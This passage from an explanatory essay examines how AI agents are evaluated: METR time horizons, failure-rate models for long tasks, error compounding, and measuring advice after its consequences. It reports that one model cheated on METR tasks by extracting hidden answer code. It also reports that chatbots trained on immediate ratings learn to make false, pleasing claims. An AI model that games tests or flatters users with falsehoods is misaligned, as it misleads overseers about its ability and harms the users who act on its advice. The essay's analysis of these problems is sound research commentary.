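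The models did much worse on work that needs judgment. In one of the new tasks they designed evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another they graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. A likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding correct answers. This works well for code and mathematics, which a computer can check at once, but is harder for choosing a research direction, where it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

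Scoring a philosophical argument can be quick, so task length alone would not have predicted this weakness. In earlier work, METR similarly found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. An AI could therefore have a horizon of a working week on well-specified, automatically scored tasks and a much shorter one on ordinary work.

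In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares METR-style horizons with data that OpenAI and Google have released on how their models perform on research tasks inside the companies. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons for the same models are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. However, Naam extrapolated the METR-style horizons from the models' scores on an index of other benchmarks, and the companies may define success differently from METR. A two- or threefold error in METR's measurements would explain only a small part of such a gap, so most of it probably comes from the extrapolation, the definitions of success or the tasks themselves.

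### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

Cotra reports that the 95% confidence interval around the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than twice the length of any task METR had at the time. Because there were few failures on long tasks to show where the success rate falls, the estimate depends on a handful of tasks and on the assumed shape of the fitted curve.

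| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- |
| Standard method | 12 h |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as passed | 9 h |
| Same steepness for every model | about 8 h 20 min |
| Correction for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |

The second row is odd because giving the agent a better record shortens its 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take a person a few minutes or less. A steep logistic curve assigns almost no probability to such failures, so the fitting procedure flattens the whole curve. The flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, where there are few tasks to constrain it. Removing the failures makes the curve steeper, which cuts the 50% horizon to 9 hours and almost doubles the 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

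The last row comes almost entirely from five public machine-learning research tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 did far better on most of them than its predecessor had. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them, and METR suspects that the result simply shows how much a few tasks can matter.

Human times are also noisy. METR calculates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. Averaging several attempts helps, but many long tasks have only an estimate. The tasks recorded as longest will tend to be ones whose lengths were overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models. METR's rough correction lowers those horizons by about 30%, although METR cannot rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

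Leaving out failed human attempts has the opposite effect. If several people give up on a task and one quick person finishes it, the recorded time is too short. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failures raised horizons by 28–47%. This correction is about the same size as METR's, so it is hard to say whether the published horizons are too long or too short.

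Cheating also makes the horizon harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR found that the measured horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts. Counting them as passes would credit the model with work it didn't do, but counting them as failures could understate what it can do without cheating.

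### Why the trend is sturdier than the horizons

These problems affect the doubling time much less than the horizons. ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in human times as large as the usual spread between people would change each horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

If every recorded human time were twice the true one, every horizon would also be twice its true length. An increase from 2 hours to 8 would really be an increase from 1 hour to 4, which is still two doublings over the same period.

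Only an error that changes with task length can distort the trend. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have assigned more skilled people to the harder tasks, though this can't be checked from the public data. The recorded times for long tasks would then be too short compared with those for easy ones, and the true horizon would be growing faster than the chart shows.

A steady doubling time need not mean steady improvement, though. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line relation between task difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve fitted to results from 26 AI models. Difficulty rose roughly in a straight line over most of the range, but a typical 30-minute task was only slightly harder for an AI than a typical 2-minute one. An increase in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore reflects much less improvement than an increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours,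 although both are tenfold.

The same could happen at the long end. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the line will continue for tasks beyond 30 hours, where difficulty might rise unusually slowly or unusually fast. If week-long tasks were scarcely harder for an AI than 20-hour ones, a small improvement would raise horizons sharply. They question what the growth in METR's horizons means, but do not dispute that it has been exponential so far.

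A horizon also makes sense only if the time a task takes people predicts whether AI will succeed at it. Human time predicts success well on METR's software tasks, but Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak link for questions about videos, and that a later study also found a weak link across a wide range of economically useful tasks. Where the link is weak, an evaluator can still rank models by ability, but a horizon in hours would be misleading.

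### Why there is no 99% horizon

METR doesn't publish horizons at 99% success, the sort of figure someone would want before leaving an agent unsupervised with important work. A 99% horizon calculated from the formula isn't trustworthy. The published 50% and 80% horizons of Claude Opus 4.6 imply a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, while the version with a shared steepness implies about two minutes. The two versions differ by a factor of 1.4 at 50% and by more than six at 99%.

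An agent would have to pass about 300 independent tasks of similar length without a failure to show directly, with 95% confidence, that its success rate is above 99%. Running the same few tasks many times would not provide the same evidence, because an agent tends to get the same result each time. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all passes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if only task length and chance mattered.

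The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If 2% of them are broken or unfair, even a perfect agent passes only 98%, and METR points out that its estimated 99% horizon would be zero. With today's models, many of the tasks would need to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time. METR expects the true 99% horizon to be growing at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two trends are very similar, but it has no direct evidence of this.

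Very long horizons are hard to interpret because all the tasks in METR's original suite are self-contained, while most months-long projects involve working with other people. METR asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI could replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole project alone. Tasks without colleagues or managers can't distinguish between these two abilities.

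### What takes the place of a baseline

A time-horizon curve resembles a weather skill curve, but their horizons mean different things. A weather forecast reaches its forecast skill horizon when it is no better than climatology. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, a threshold chosen by convention. Even an agent that succeeds 10% of the time does better than the simplest baseline, an agent that does nothing and so fails tasks of every length.

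Forecasters can score the same quantity at every lead time, but METR has to use different tasks at different lengths, and the mix of subjects and the messiness of the tasks also change with length. Part of any drop in success rate between one-hour and eight-hour tasks may come from these changes rather than from length.

METR's curve uses people's successful attempts to set the length of a task, but it doesn't include how often people fail. Some tasks have no measured time because nobody completed them. Long tasks lack a measured time more often, which suggests that people, like AI, complete fewer of them, although some people may decline to try or give up out of boredom.

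Judging whether an agent's decline is unusual requires human success rates on the same tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 50% of eight-hour tasks, which gives it a 50% horizon of eight hours regardless of how people perform. If skilled people succeed on 95% of the one-hour tasks and 50% of the eight-hour tasks, the agent trails them by 15 percentage points on the shorter tasks and matches them on the longer ones. If they instead succeed on 90% of the eight-hour tasks, the agent's gap grows from 15 points to 40.

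A fair comparison with human success rates needs a time limit, and the results depend heavily on that limit. METR's note treats people's completion times as spread evenly around the task's length on a logarithmic scale, so about half of the people who would eventually succeed need longer than that length. Someone who had to stop after eight hours would finish an eight-hour task at most half the time, no better than an agent with an eight-hour horizon. With 16 hours, the figure would rise to about 81%, given the spread that METR estimated. To tell whether an agent is less reliable than a person on long tasks, an evaluator needs to report the human success rate at each task length and how much time people had.

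## Why longer plans fail more often

A longer plan gives an agent more chances to fail. If nothing else changed with length, an evaluator could calculate an agent's failure rate on long tasks from its failure rate on short ones. In practice, the failure rate on long tasks also depends on how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, whether a longer task makes each step harder, and how well the agent repairs its mistakes.

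### A constant chance of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest model. It assumes a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent that hasn't yet failed has the same chance of failing in each further minute of the task, measured in human time. The agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive atom, and this half-life is METR's 50% horizon:

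success rate = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the task's length and h is the 50% horizon. Doubling the length squares the success rate, so an agent that completes a one-day task half the time completes a two-day task a quarter of the time. This would happen if each task consisted of many subtasks with independent chances of failure, and failing any one subtask meant failing the whole task.

An evaluator can use the model to calculate every other horizon from h. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 4 hours, these come to 77, 36 and 3.5 minutes. The 99% horizon needs about six doublings to reach 4 hours, which would take about three and a half years if horizons doubled every seven months, or 22 months if they doubled every 3.6 months, the recent pace.

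METR's logistic curve can look almost the same on short tasks. The table compares the two curves for the agent with a 4-hour horizon, using a steepness of b = 1 for the logistic curve.

| Task length in human time | 30 min | 1 h | 2 h | 4 h | 8 h | 16 h | 32 h |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant hazard | 92% | 84% | 71% | 50% | 25% | 6% | 0.4% |
| Logistic curve | 89% | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% | 11% |

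Below 4 hours, the curves differ by at most five percentage points. An evaluator would need several hundred independent one-hour tasks to reliably tell an 84% success rate from an 80% one, more than the 228 tasks in METR's whole suite. But at 16 hours, one curve predicts three times the success rate of the other.

Ord found that the constant-hazard curve fitted METR's 2025 results about as well as the logistic curve, though without a formal statistical comparison. People's results did not follow the constant-hazard curve. They succeeded on about 50% of 90-minute tasks, so a constant hazard would give 6% at 12 hours, but their actual success rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the human data may simply have combined people of different ability.

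### Does the hazard fall during a task?

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard and concluded that an agent's hazard rate probably falls as it works. The evidence was an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last:

success rate = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

The hazard is constant if κ is 1, falls during the task if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of κ were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

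With κ = 0.6, the agent with a 4-hour horizon succeeds on 20% of 16-hour tasks instead of 6%, but on only 74% of one-hour tasks instead of 84%. Its 99% horizon falls from 3.5 minutes to 12 seconds. The logistic curve fits METR's data slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, but he says the data cannot show which curve is right.

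The Effective Altruism Forum post *on economics of a s i agents* argues that dividing a long plan among several agents is strictly worse than letting one agent retry, because each new agent starts again at the high early failure rate. This advice is sound only if the failure rate falls over the course of each task.

### Easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) argues that METR's curve can't establish that the hazard changes within a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same shape even if the hazard is constant within every task. For example, half the tasks of every length might be easy for an agent, with a half-life of 16 hours, and half might be hard, with a half-life of one hour.

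| Task length | 1 h | 2 h | 4 h | 8 h | 16 h |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success on easy tasks | 96% | 92% | 84% | 71% | 50% |
| Success on hard tasks | 50% | 25% | 6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Success on all tasks | 73% | 58% | 45% | 36% | 25% |

The agent succeeds on 45% of 4-hour tasks and 36% of 8-hour tasks, more than the 20% that squaring 45% would predict. At 4 hours it already fails nearly all the hard tasks, so the extra length reduces its successes only on the easy ones. The bottom row alone could mislead a reader into thinking that the agent becomes steadier as it works.

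Zhao proves that a mixture of constant hazards can produce any logistic curve with a steepness of 1 or less. A curve meets this condition if its 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 easily meets it, with an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes and a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Its curve is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. When Zhao simulated tasks of varied difficulty with constant hazards, the Weibull fit gave κ = 0.53, close to Hamilton's estimates for real agents. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

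Tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, though researchers disagree about how much. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis from February 2026, estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an 80% horizon of 21 minutes on tasks of typical difficulty for their length. For tasks picked at random, the estimate is only 0.8 minutes, because the hardest tasks lower the average. METR's figure was 15 minutes. A statistician who works with METR replied that a similar statistical model had given 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models. The statistician suggested that the reanalysis overstates how much difficulty varies because it treats rough estimates of how long tasks take humans as exact, so an error in a task's recorded length looks like unusual difficulty.

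### What repeated runs add

Running each task more than once helps to distinguish a changing hazard from a mixture of easy and hard tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds on half its attempts at tasks of a given length. If it has a 50% chance on every task, two runs of the same task will both succeed 25% of the time. If it always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, both runs will succeed 50% of the time. METR's data lie between these extremes. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs agree more often than expected by chance.

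Zhao uses this agreement to estimate how the hazard changes within a task. If the hazard is constant, two runs of a 4-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of an 8-hour task of the same difficulty per hour. In the example above, both 4-hour runs succeed in 36% of cases, the same rate as for one 8-hour run. If the hazard rises during a task, two runs carry the same total risk as one run of a task less than twice as long, or more than twice as long if the hazard falls.

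In the newer of METR's two public data sets, the median model of 20 was as likely to succeed twice in a row on a task as to succeed once on a task about 1.6 times as long. A constant hazard would make that ratio 2, so the result points to a rising hazard, the opposite of Hamilton's conclusion. The margin of error excluded a constant hazard for nine of the ten models with the longest horizons, but for none of them when Zhao used only tasks that people had completed and timed. Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling hazard in any of the main analyses.

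These estimates assume that the first part of a long task is as hard as a short task. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 50% of two-hour tasks. It might get through the first hour of a two-hour task 80% of the time and then the second hour 62.5% of the time, in which case the hazard rises. Or two-hour tasks might be harder from the start, and the agent might get through each hour about 71% of the time. Repeating the task and recording only whether the agent passes at the end can't distinguish these cases, but checking its progress after the first hour would.

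### Early steps become harder in longer tasks

Zhao ran such a check with simple arithmetic. The model starts with a number and, at each step, multiplies it by one number and adds another, reading these from two given lists. The 24-step version of each task is the first half of the 48-step version.

Qwen3-8B, a small open model that reasons before it answers, tried 100 of these tasks eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 87.1% of runs when the task had 24 steps and in 71.6% when it had 48, a drop of 15.5 percentage points. In tests with new tasks, the drop was between 9.5 and 14 points.

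The effect was larger in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Since 24 steps were too easy for it, Zhao compared tasks of 48 and 96 steps. Its accuracy on the first 48 steps was 31.5 points lower in the 96-step tasks. It gave no readable answer in 69 of the 800 96-step runs. Even if all of those had been correct on the first 48 steps, the drop would have been at least 22.8 points.

Longer input explained the largest part of the effect. To separate the causes, Zhao gave the models the longer lists but asked for only the first half of the answers. For Qwen3-8B, longer lists lowered accuracy by 11.5 points, and asking for more answers made little difference. For gpt-oss-20b, longer lists cost 17 points and asking for more answers cost 11. (An extra instruction in the prompt accounts for the remaining few points.)

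The longer lists added only 144 tokens to Qwen3-8B's input, a small amount for a modern model, but they also led it to write 1.4 times as much. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the model made more mistakes because it had trouble finding the right numbers in a longer list or because its reasoning was longer.

On at least some of the tasks, failures also became more likely in the second half of a run than in the first. In the first experiment, the share of Qwen3-8B's runs with all 48 steps right was about 50 percentage points below the lowest share possible if the risk of a first error at each step had stayed constant or fallen. This comparison uses two points in the same runs, so it requires no assumptions about shorter tasks.

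When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new task, its error rate fell back to that of a short task. Dividing the work therefore helped on this task, contrary to the forum post's advice. But it required a verified intermediate value, which real projects often lack. Both models are also small, and the tasks are unlike an agent's usual work. The same effect would appear in METR's data if tasks that take people longer also give the agent more to read at the start, but nobody has checked whether they do.

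### Small errors and long plans

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied why models fail at long tasks even when they know exactly what to do. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never repairs an error, the number of steps it can complete half the time is

steps = ln 0.5 ÷ ln p

This gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement of 0.9 percentage points, which a single-step test might barely detect, lets the model complete plans ten times as long.

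Their experiment removed the need for planning. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. On each turn, they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. They tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, at first without letting them reason. All but the smallest model in each family got the first turn right almost every time. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs.

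Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, an effect they call self-conditioning. This may happen because language models learn to continue a text in the way it began, so a history full of errors makes another error more likely.

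Very large models also had this problem. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but less accurate when it contained errors.

Training the Qwen3 models to reason stopped earlier mistakes from causing later ones. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step was not enough to achieve this.

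Reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps a model could complete in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 completed at most six. With it, GPT-5 completed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were equally likely at every step, GPT-5 made about one error every 9,800 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet about one every 1,900. On that assumption, GPT-5 completed about five times as many steps as Claude 4 Sonnet with an accuracy per step only 0.04 percentage points higher.

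Self-conditioning, in which a model imitates its own earlier mistakes, doesn't explain Zhao's results. When Qwen3-8B was reasoning and had made no earlier mistake in its answer, its chance of an error in steps 19 to 24 was still 1.8% in 24-step tasks and 13.4% in 48-step tasks.

A later experiment suggests that information carried from step to step is especially easy to disrupt. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) gave Qwen3 models of the same sizes the easier task of keeping a written count that rose by one each time. The models could do this over runs in which they would have failed to keep the running total. Extra blocks of text in the context disrupted the count far more than they disrupted work on the current item.

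Much newer models also do worse as the number of steps grows. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests how well models write code for 3D scenes in which one event sets off the next. Fable 5.1's score dropped sharply at around five steps. GPT-6 Astra's declined more gradually, but at 13 steps it was about a fifth of its score on short sequences. GPT-6 Astra's score declined least when the model ran inside Codex CLI, software that lets it work as a coding agent. Being able to run and revise its code may have helped, but the benchmark doesn't isolate the reason.

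### Checking, going back and asking for help

Weather forecasts and agents' plans both accumulate errors, but an agent can run a test, see it fail and return to an earlier version. A weather model can't check its forecast against weather that hasn't happened yet, so weather services can correct errors only by starting a new forecast from fresh observations, much as Zhao restarted Qwen3-8B from the correct value at step 24.

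Errors also behave differently in plans than in weather forecasts. Small errors in a forecast grow gradually until they spoil it. An agent's mistake may be harmless, such as a clumsy file name, or it may ruin the project at once, even if every earlier step was correct.

An agent that repairs its errors can complete long plans much more often. Suppose a plan has 100 steps, the agent has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, and any unrepaired error ruins the plan. The agent succeeds 37% of the time if it repairs none of its errors, and 90% of the time if it finds and repairs nine in ten.

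The models in Sinha and colleagues' experiments were poor at checking their own work. When instructed to recheck the previous total at every turn, the Gemma3 models improved at first, but the checks filled their context windows sooner and their accuracy collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made new arithmetic errors during the check. Removing older turns from the context worked better because the context then contained fewer of the model's own mistakes, but this suits only tasks that don't depend on those turns.

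Agents also get stuck in more realistic settings. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. In one of these failures, an agent shopping online kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results.

Self-conditioning matters most when recovery is possible, because the first mistake may lead to others that prevent the agent from repairing it. If any mistake fails the task, it makes no difference whether the first leads to more.

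Asking a person to check the work can help where the agent's own checks fail. An agent with a constant hazard and a 4-hour half-life completes an 8-hour task 25% of the time.

| Help from a person who checks the work | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 25% |
| One check at the end, with one retry of the whole task | 44% |
| A check after each 4 hours, with one retry of each part | 56% |
| A check after each hour, with one retry of each part | 81% |

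These figures assume that the person catches every error and that each retry's chance of success is independent of earlier attempts. The second assumption is doubtful, because repeated runs of the same task tend to end the same way. An agent that keeps failing at the same point probably needs advice more than another attempt. A test in which it has nobody to ask can't measure how well it uses advice or whether it knows when to ask for it.

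### Predicting long tasks from short tests

Suppose an agent passes 90% of one-hour tests. The table uses invented numbers to show how often it would complete eight-hour tasks under each of four mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Assumption | Success at 8 hours | Evidence that would reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant hazard | A 10% chance of failing in every hour | 43% | The same chance of failing in each part of a task, whatever its length |
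| Easy and hard tasks | A 2% chance an hour on half the tasks and 18% on the rest | 53% | Several runs of each of many different tasks |
| Harder steps in longer tasks | A 20% chance an hour in eight-hour tasks | 17% | The same checkpoint in short and long versions of a task |
| Later repairs | The agent repairs half the errors that would have failed a one-hour test | 66% | Long runs in which the agent can test and revise its work |

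Every row has the same one-hour score, so an evaluator could not choose between the predictions by running more one-hour tests scored only at the end. Several mechanisms can also act at once and cancel out. An agent that succeeded on 43% of eight-hour tasks might have a constant hazard, or long tasks might be harder for it and its repairs might offset the added difficulty.

Self-conditioning is easy to miss in short tests because a one-hour run may end soon after the first mistake. An evaluator can test for it by putting mistakes into the agent's history, as Sinha and colleagues did, and checking whether the agent corrects them or makes more.

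Checkpoints need not take much extra work. Zhao suggests that benchmarks that already repeat runs should also record whether each run is still correct at a fixed point, and include tasks of different lengths that begin in the same way. The same task doesn't have to appear at both lengths. Zhao repeatedly split 100 tasks at random, keeping only the short-version results for 50 and the long-version results for the other 50. The effect was still detectable in every split of one experiment and in 76% of the splits of another.

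## Advice and plans judged at once and after their consequences

An agent's code passes or fails its tests within minutes, but advice to change jobs or confront a friend may take months to prove right or wrong. Evaluators often ask someone to rate it straight away instead. The usual argument for doing so is this:

1. Users, or experts who read the advice, can judge it when they get it.
2. Advice that they judge to be good tends to benefit people later.
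3. So immediate ratings measure how far people can depend on the adviser.

The argument works for advice that a user can check, such as a spreadsheet formula they can try at once. Medical advice is harder to check. In *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, a press release about a large user study, Bean, Rocher and colleagues (2026) report that chatbots gave inaccurate and inconsistent information and helped people less than search engines did. A user who asks only once can't see the inconsistency.

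To test the argument, a researcher has to measure the same advice twice, once when people receive it and again after they have acted on it.

### Pleasing answers that cost the user

A rating given straight after a conversation depends on how the user expects things to turn out, and the AI's answer shapes that expectation. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three on sale has it. A truthful chatbot says so, and the shopper buys nothing and rates the chatbot 3 out of 5. A chatbot that falsely claims one of them is 8K gets 5 out of 5, because the shopper expects to be happy with the television. If developers train the chatbot to earn high ratings, such false claims will become more common.

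Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, describe the problem with two quantities. The foresight value is the benefit users expect, given what they believe after the conversation. The hindsight value is the benefit expected by someone whose beliefs don't depend on what the AI told the user. An AI can raise the foresight value just by making the user more optimistic, but to raise the hindsight value it has to lead the user to a better choice.

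Liang and colleagues' remedy is to show evaluators a simulated outcome before asking for a rating. They trained two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, to advise on shopping, restaurants and courses. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers, simulated the outcomes and gave the ratings. In the shopping task, customers who bought nothing had a utility of 0 and those whose purchase lacked the required feature had −1. For everyone else, utility was the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price they paid. Training Llama-2-7B on immediate ratings raised customers' satisfaction but lowered their utility below zero, so they would have been better off buying nothing.

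Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, half with each version. Participants asked the chatbot about products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

| How the chatbot was trained | Immediate rating (1–5) | Rating after the outcome (1–5) | Utility | Regretted the decision |
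| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| On feedback after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

An evaluator with only the immediate ratings would have called the two chatbots equally good. But for the chatbot trained on simulated outcomes, people who gave higher immediate ratings also tended to have higher utility, while there was no significant correlation for the other chatbot. This suggests that immediate ratings can be informative about an honest adviser but become much less so once developers train on them.

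The experiment followed up after only minutes. The "consequence" was a fact about the product that the chatbot already had, and participants chose from a short list of questions with pre-generated answers. The experiment therefore supports the mechanism but does not measure how often commercial chatbots mislead people in this way.

Liang and colleagues argue that the simulated outcomes don't have to be accurate, because the chatbot's answers can't influence the errors in them, so it has no incentive to deceive. Even without that incentive, inaccurate simulations could reward bad advice. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a flimsy washing machine will last ten years, a chatbot trained on its outcomes will learn to recommend that machine.

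### What reviewers missed on paper

In the study of research ideas described at the start, expert reviewers also rated the AI's plans much higher as written proposals than after three months of work on them. Si and colleagues read the reviewers' comments to find out why. Reviewers of the written ideas often assumed that the method would work, and some said that their score depended on it. Reviewers of the finished projects could see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons with earlier methods, high computing costs and other weaknesses that hardly any reviewers of the written ideas had raised.

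A plan's score on paper correlated only weakly with its final score on most measures. For excitement about the AI's ideas, the correlation was moderately negative, but this estimate is imprecise because there were only 24 AI ideas.

The human ideas scored 4.91 for novelty before they were carried out and 4.90 afterwards, while the AI's ideas fell from 5.78 to 4.73. Carrying out an idea doesn't change how new it is, so the drop suggests that the first group of reviewers misjudged the ideas' novelty, not their future results. Perhaps a finished paper makes it easier to see what a method actually does.

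The researchers who carried out the ideas also changed some details. Six of the AI's plans called for people to judge the results, which would have taken too much time and money, so the researchers used automatic scoring instead. At least one of these plans had excited reviewers partly because native speakers would judge the results. Leaving out all six plans did not change Si and colleagues' conclusions. The six arguably belong in the comparison anyway, since an impractical step is a fault in a plan.

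The study tested only ideas about ways of prompting language models, and the AI-generated ideas came from a 2024 model. Of the 66 researchers who began, 23 didn't finish, although only one of them stopped because the idea was too vague.

### Whether people follow advice and feel better

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, ran a trial of personal advice with a longer delay before follow-up (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). The researchers randomly assigned 2,302 UK residents to nine groups, and each person talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the chatbot's instructions differed slightly between these groups. The ninth group chatted about hobbies. About 95% of participants answered questions again two to three weeks later.

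By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, as did 59.5% of the hobby group, whose chatbot also made suggestions. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice. People who said right after the conversation that they intended to follow it were more likely to do so. How valuable, safe or concrete they had found the advice made no clear further difference.

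The immediate measure of well-being was misleading in the opposite direction from the shoppers' ratings. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 points lower than the hobby group on a scale that combined several questionnaires. Two to three weeks later, the gap was 0.02 points, with a 95% interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. An evaluator who measured well-being only straight after the conversation would have concluded that personal advice made people feel worse. Talking about an illness or a failing relationship may well lower someone's mood for an hour without doing lasting harm.

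Later ratings can mislead too. People who had followed the advice rated its benefit about one point higher on a 5-point scale than people who had not, and their well-being had improved more. The same was true in the hobby group. People who act on suggestions may already have been motivated to change, or may be more inclined to tell researchers that things are going well. Without the hobby group for comparison, the followers' answers would have looked like good evidence that advice on personal problems works.

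The trial does not show that AI advice is useless. Every participant was assigned a conversation, so both kinds of conversation could have helped equally. General well-being is also an indirect measure of advice about a job application or back pain, and the benefits of such advice might take more than three weeks to appear.

The study also provides little evidence about harmful advice, because the researchers' software replaced any message it judged harmful before participants saw it. Potentially harmful messages made up 0.09% of the total and would otherwise have reached 22 people.

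### Practice scores and test scores

In education, researchers can measure the later result with an exam. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in mathematics classes at a Turkish high school. An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports nearly a thousand pupils. After a lesson from their teacher, some pupils practised with GPT-4 through an ordinary chat interface, some used a version designed to protect learning by giving hints instead of answers, and the rest practised without AI. All of them then took a test without AI.

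| Practice with | Practice score, compared with no AI | Test score, compared with no AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor that gave hints | 127% higher | about the same |

A school judging by the practice scores would have bought either product, but the test scores don't support buying either. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers who designed the tutor, told Tech & Learning that he had expected its users to beat the pupils without AI.

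The practice score measured a pupil and an AI working together, and the test measured the pupil alone, so the passing of time probably has little to do with this reversal. Which score matters depends on what the AI is for. An accountant who will always have the software might reasonably care more about the joint score. But Hamsa Bastani said in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton that people who rely on AI while learning may never build the skills they need to use it well.

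### When an early measure can replace a late one

Researchers cannot wait years for every result, so they often use a surrogate outcome, an early measurement that stands in for a later one. Cancer researchers, for example, may measure tumour size instead of waiting to see how long patients live.

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice set out a condition for a good surrogate. Once a person's surrogate outcome is known, knowing whether they received the treatment should not help predict the late outcome. If practice scores met this condition, pupils with equal practice scores would do equally well on the test whether or not they had practised with AI. In the Turkish school, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot would almost certainly have done worse than pupils with the same practice scores who had practised without AI.

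A single surrogate rarely captures everything that a treatment does, so *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several. The method needs two data sets. One comes from an experiment on the treatment that recorded only early outcomes. The other contains both early and late outcomes for other people, and is used to predict the late outcome from the early ones. The surrogate index is that prediction, and the treatment's effect on the index is the estimate of its long-term effect.

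Suppose a trial tests an AI careers adviser, and older records link early progress to having a job a year later. In those records, each extra interview in the first month goes with a 4-point higher chance of having a job, and finishing a training course goes with a 5-point higher chance. If the adviser leads to 0.5 more interviews per person and raises the share who finish a course by 20 percentage points, its estimated effect after a year is

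0.5 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 3 percentage points

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California, with 4,405 participants and a control group of 1,040. Over nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. To find out how soon they could have known this, they built the index from the records of 13,725 people at three other sites and compared it with a naive estimate, which assumes that the average effect so far will last.

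| Data available, in quarters of a year | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
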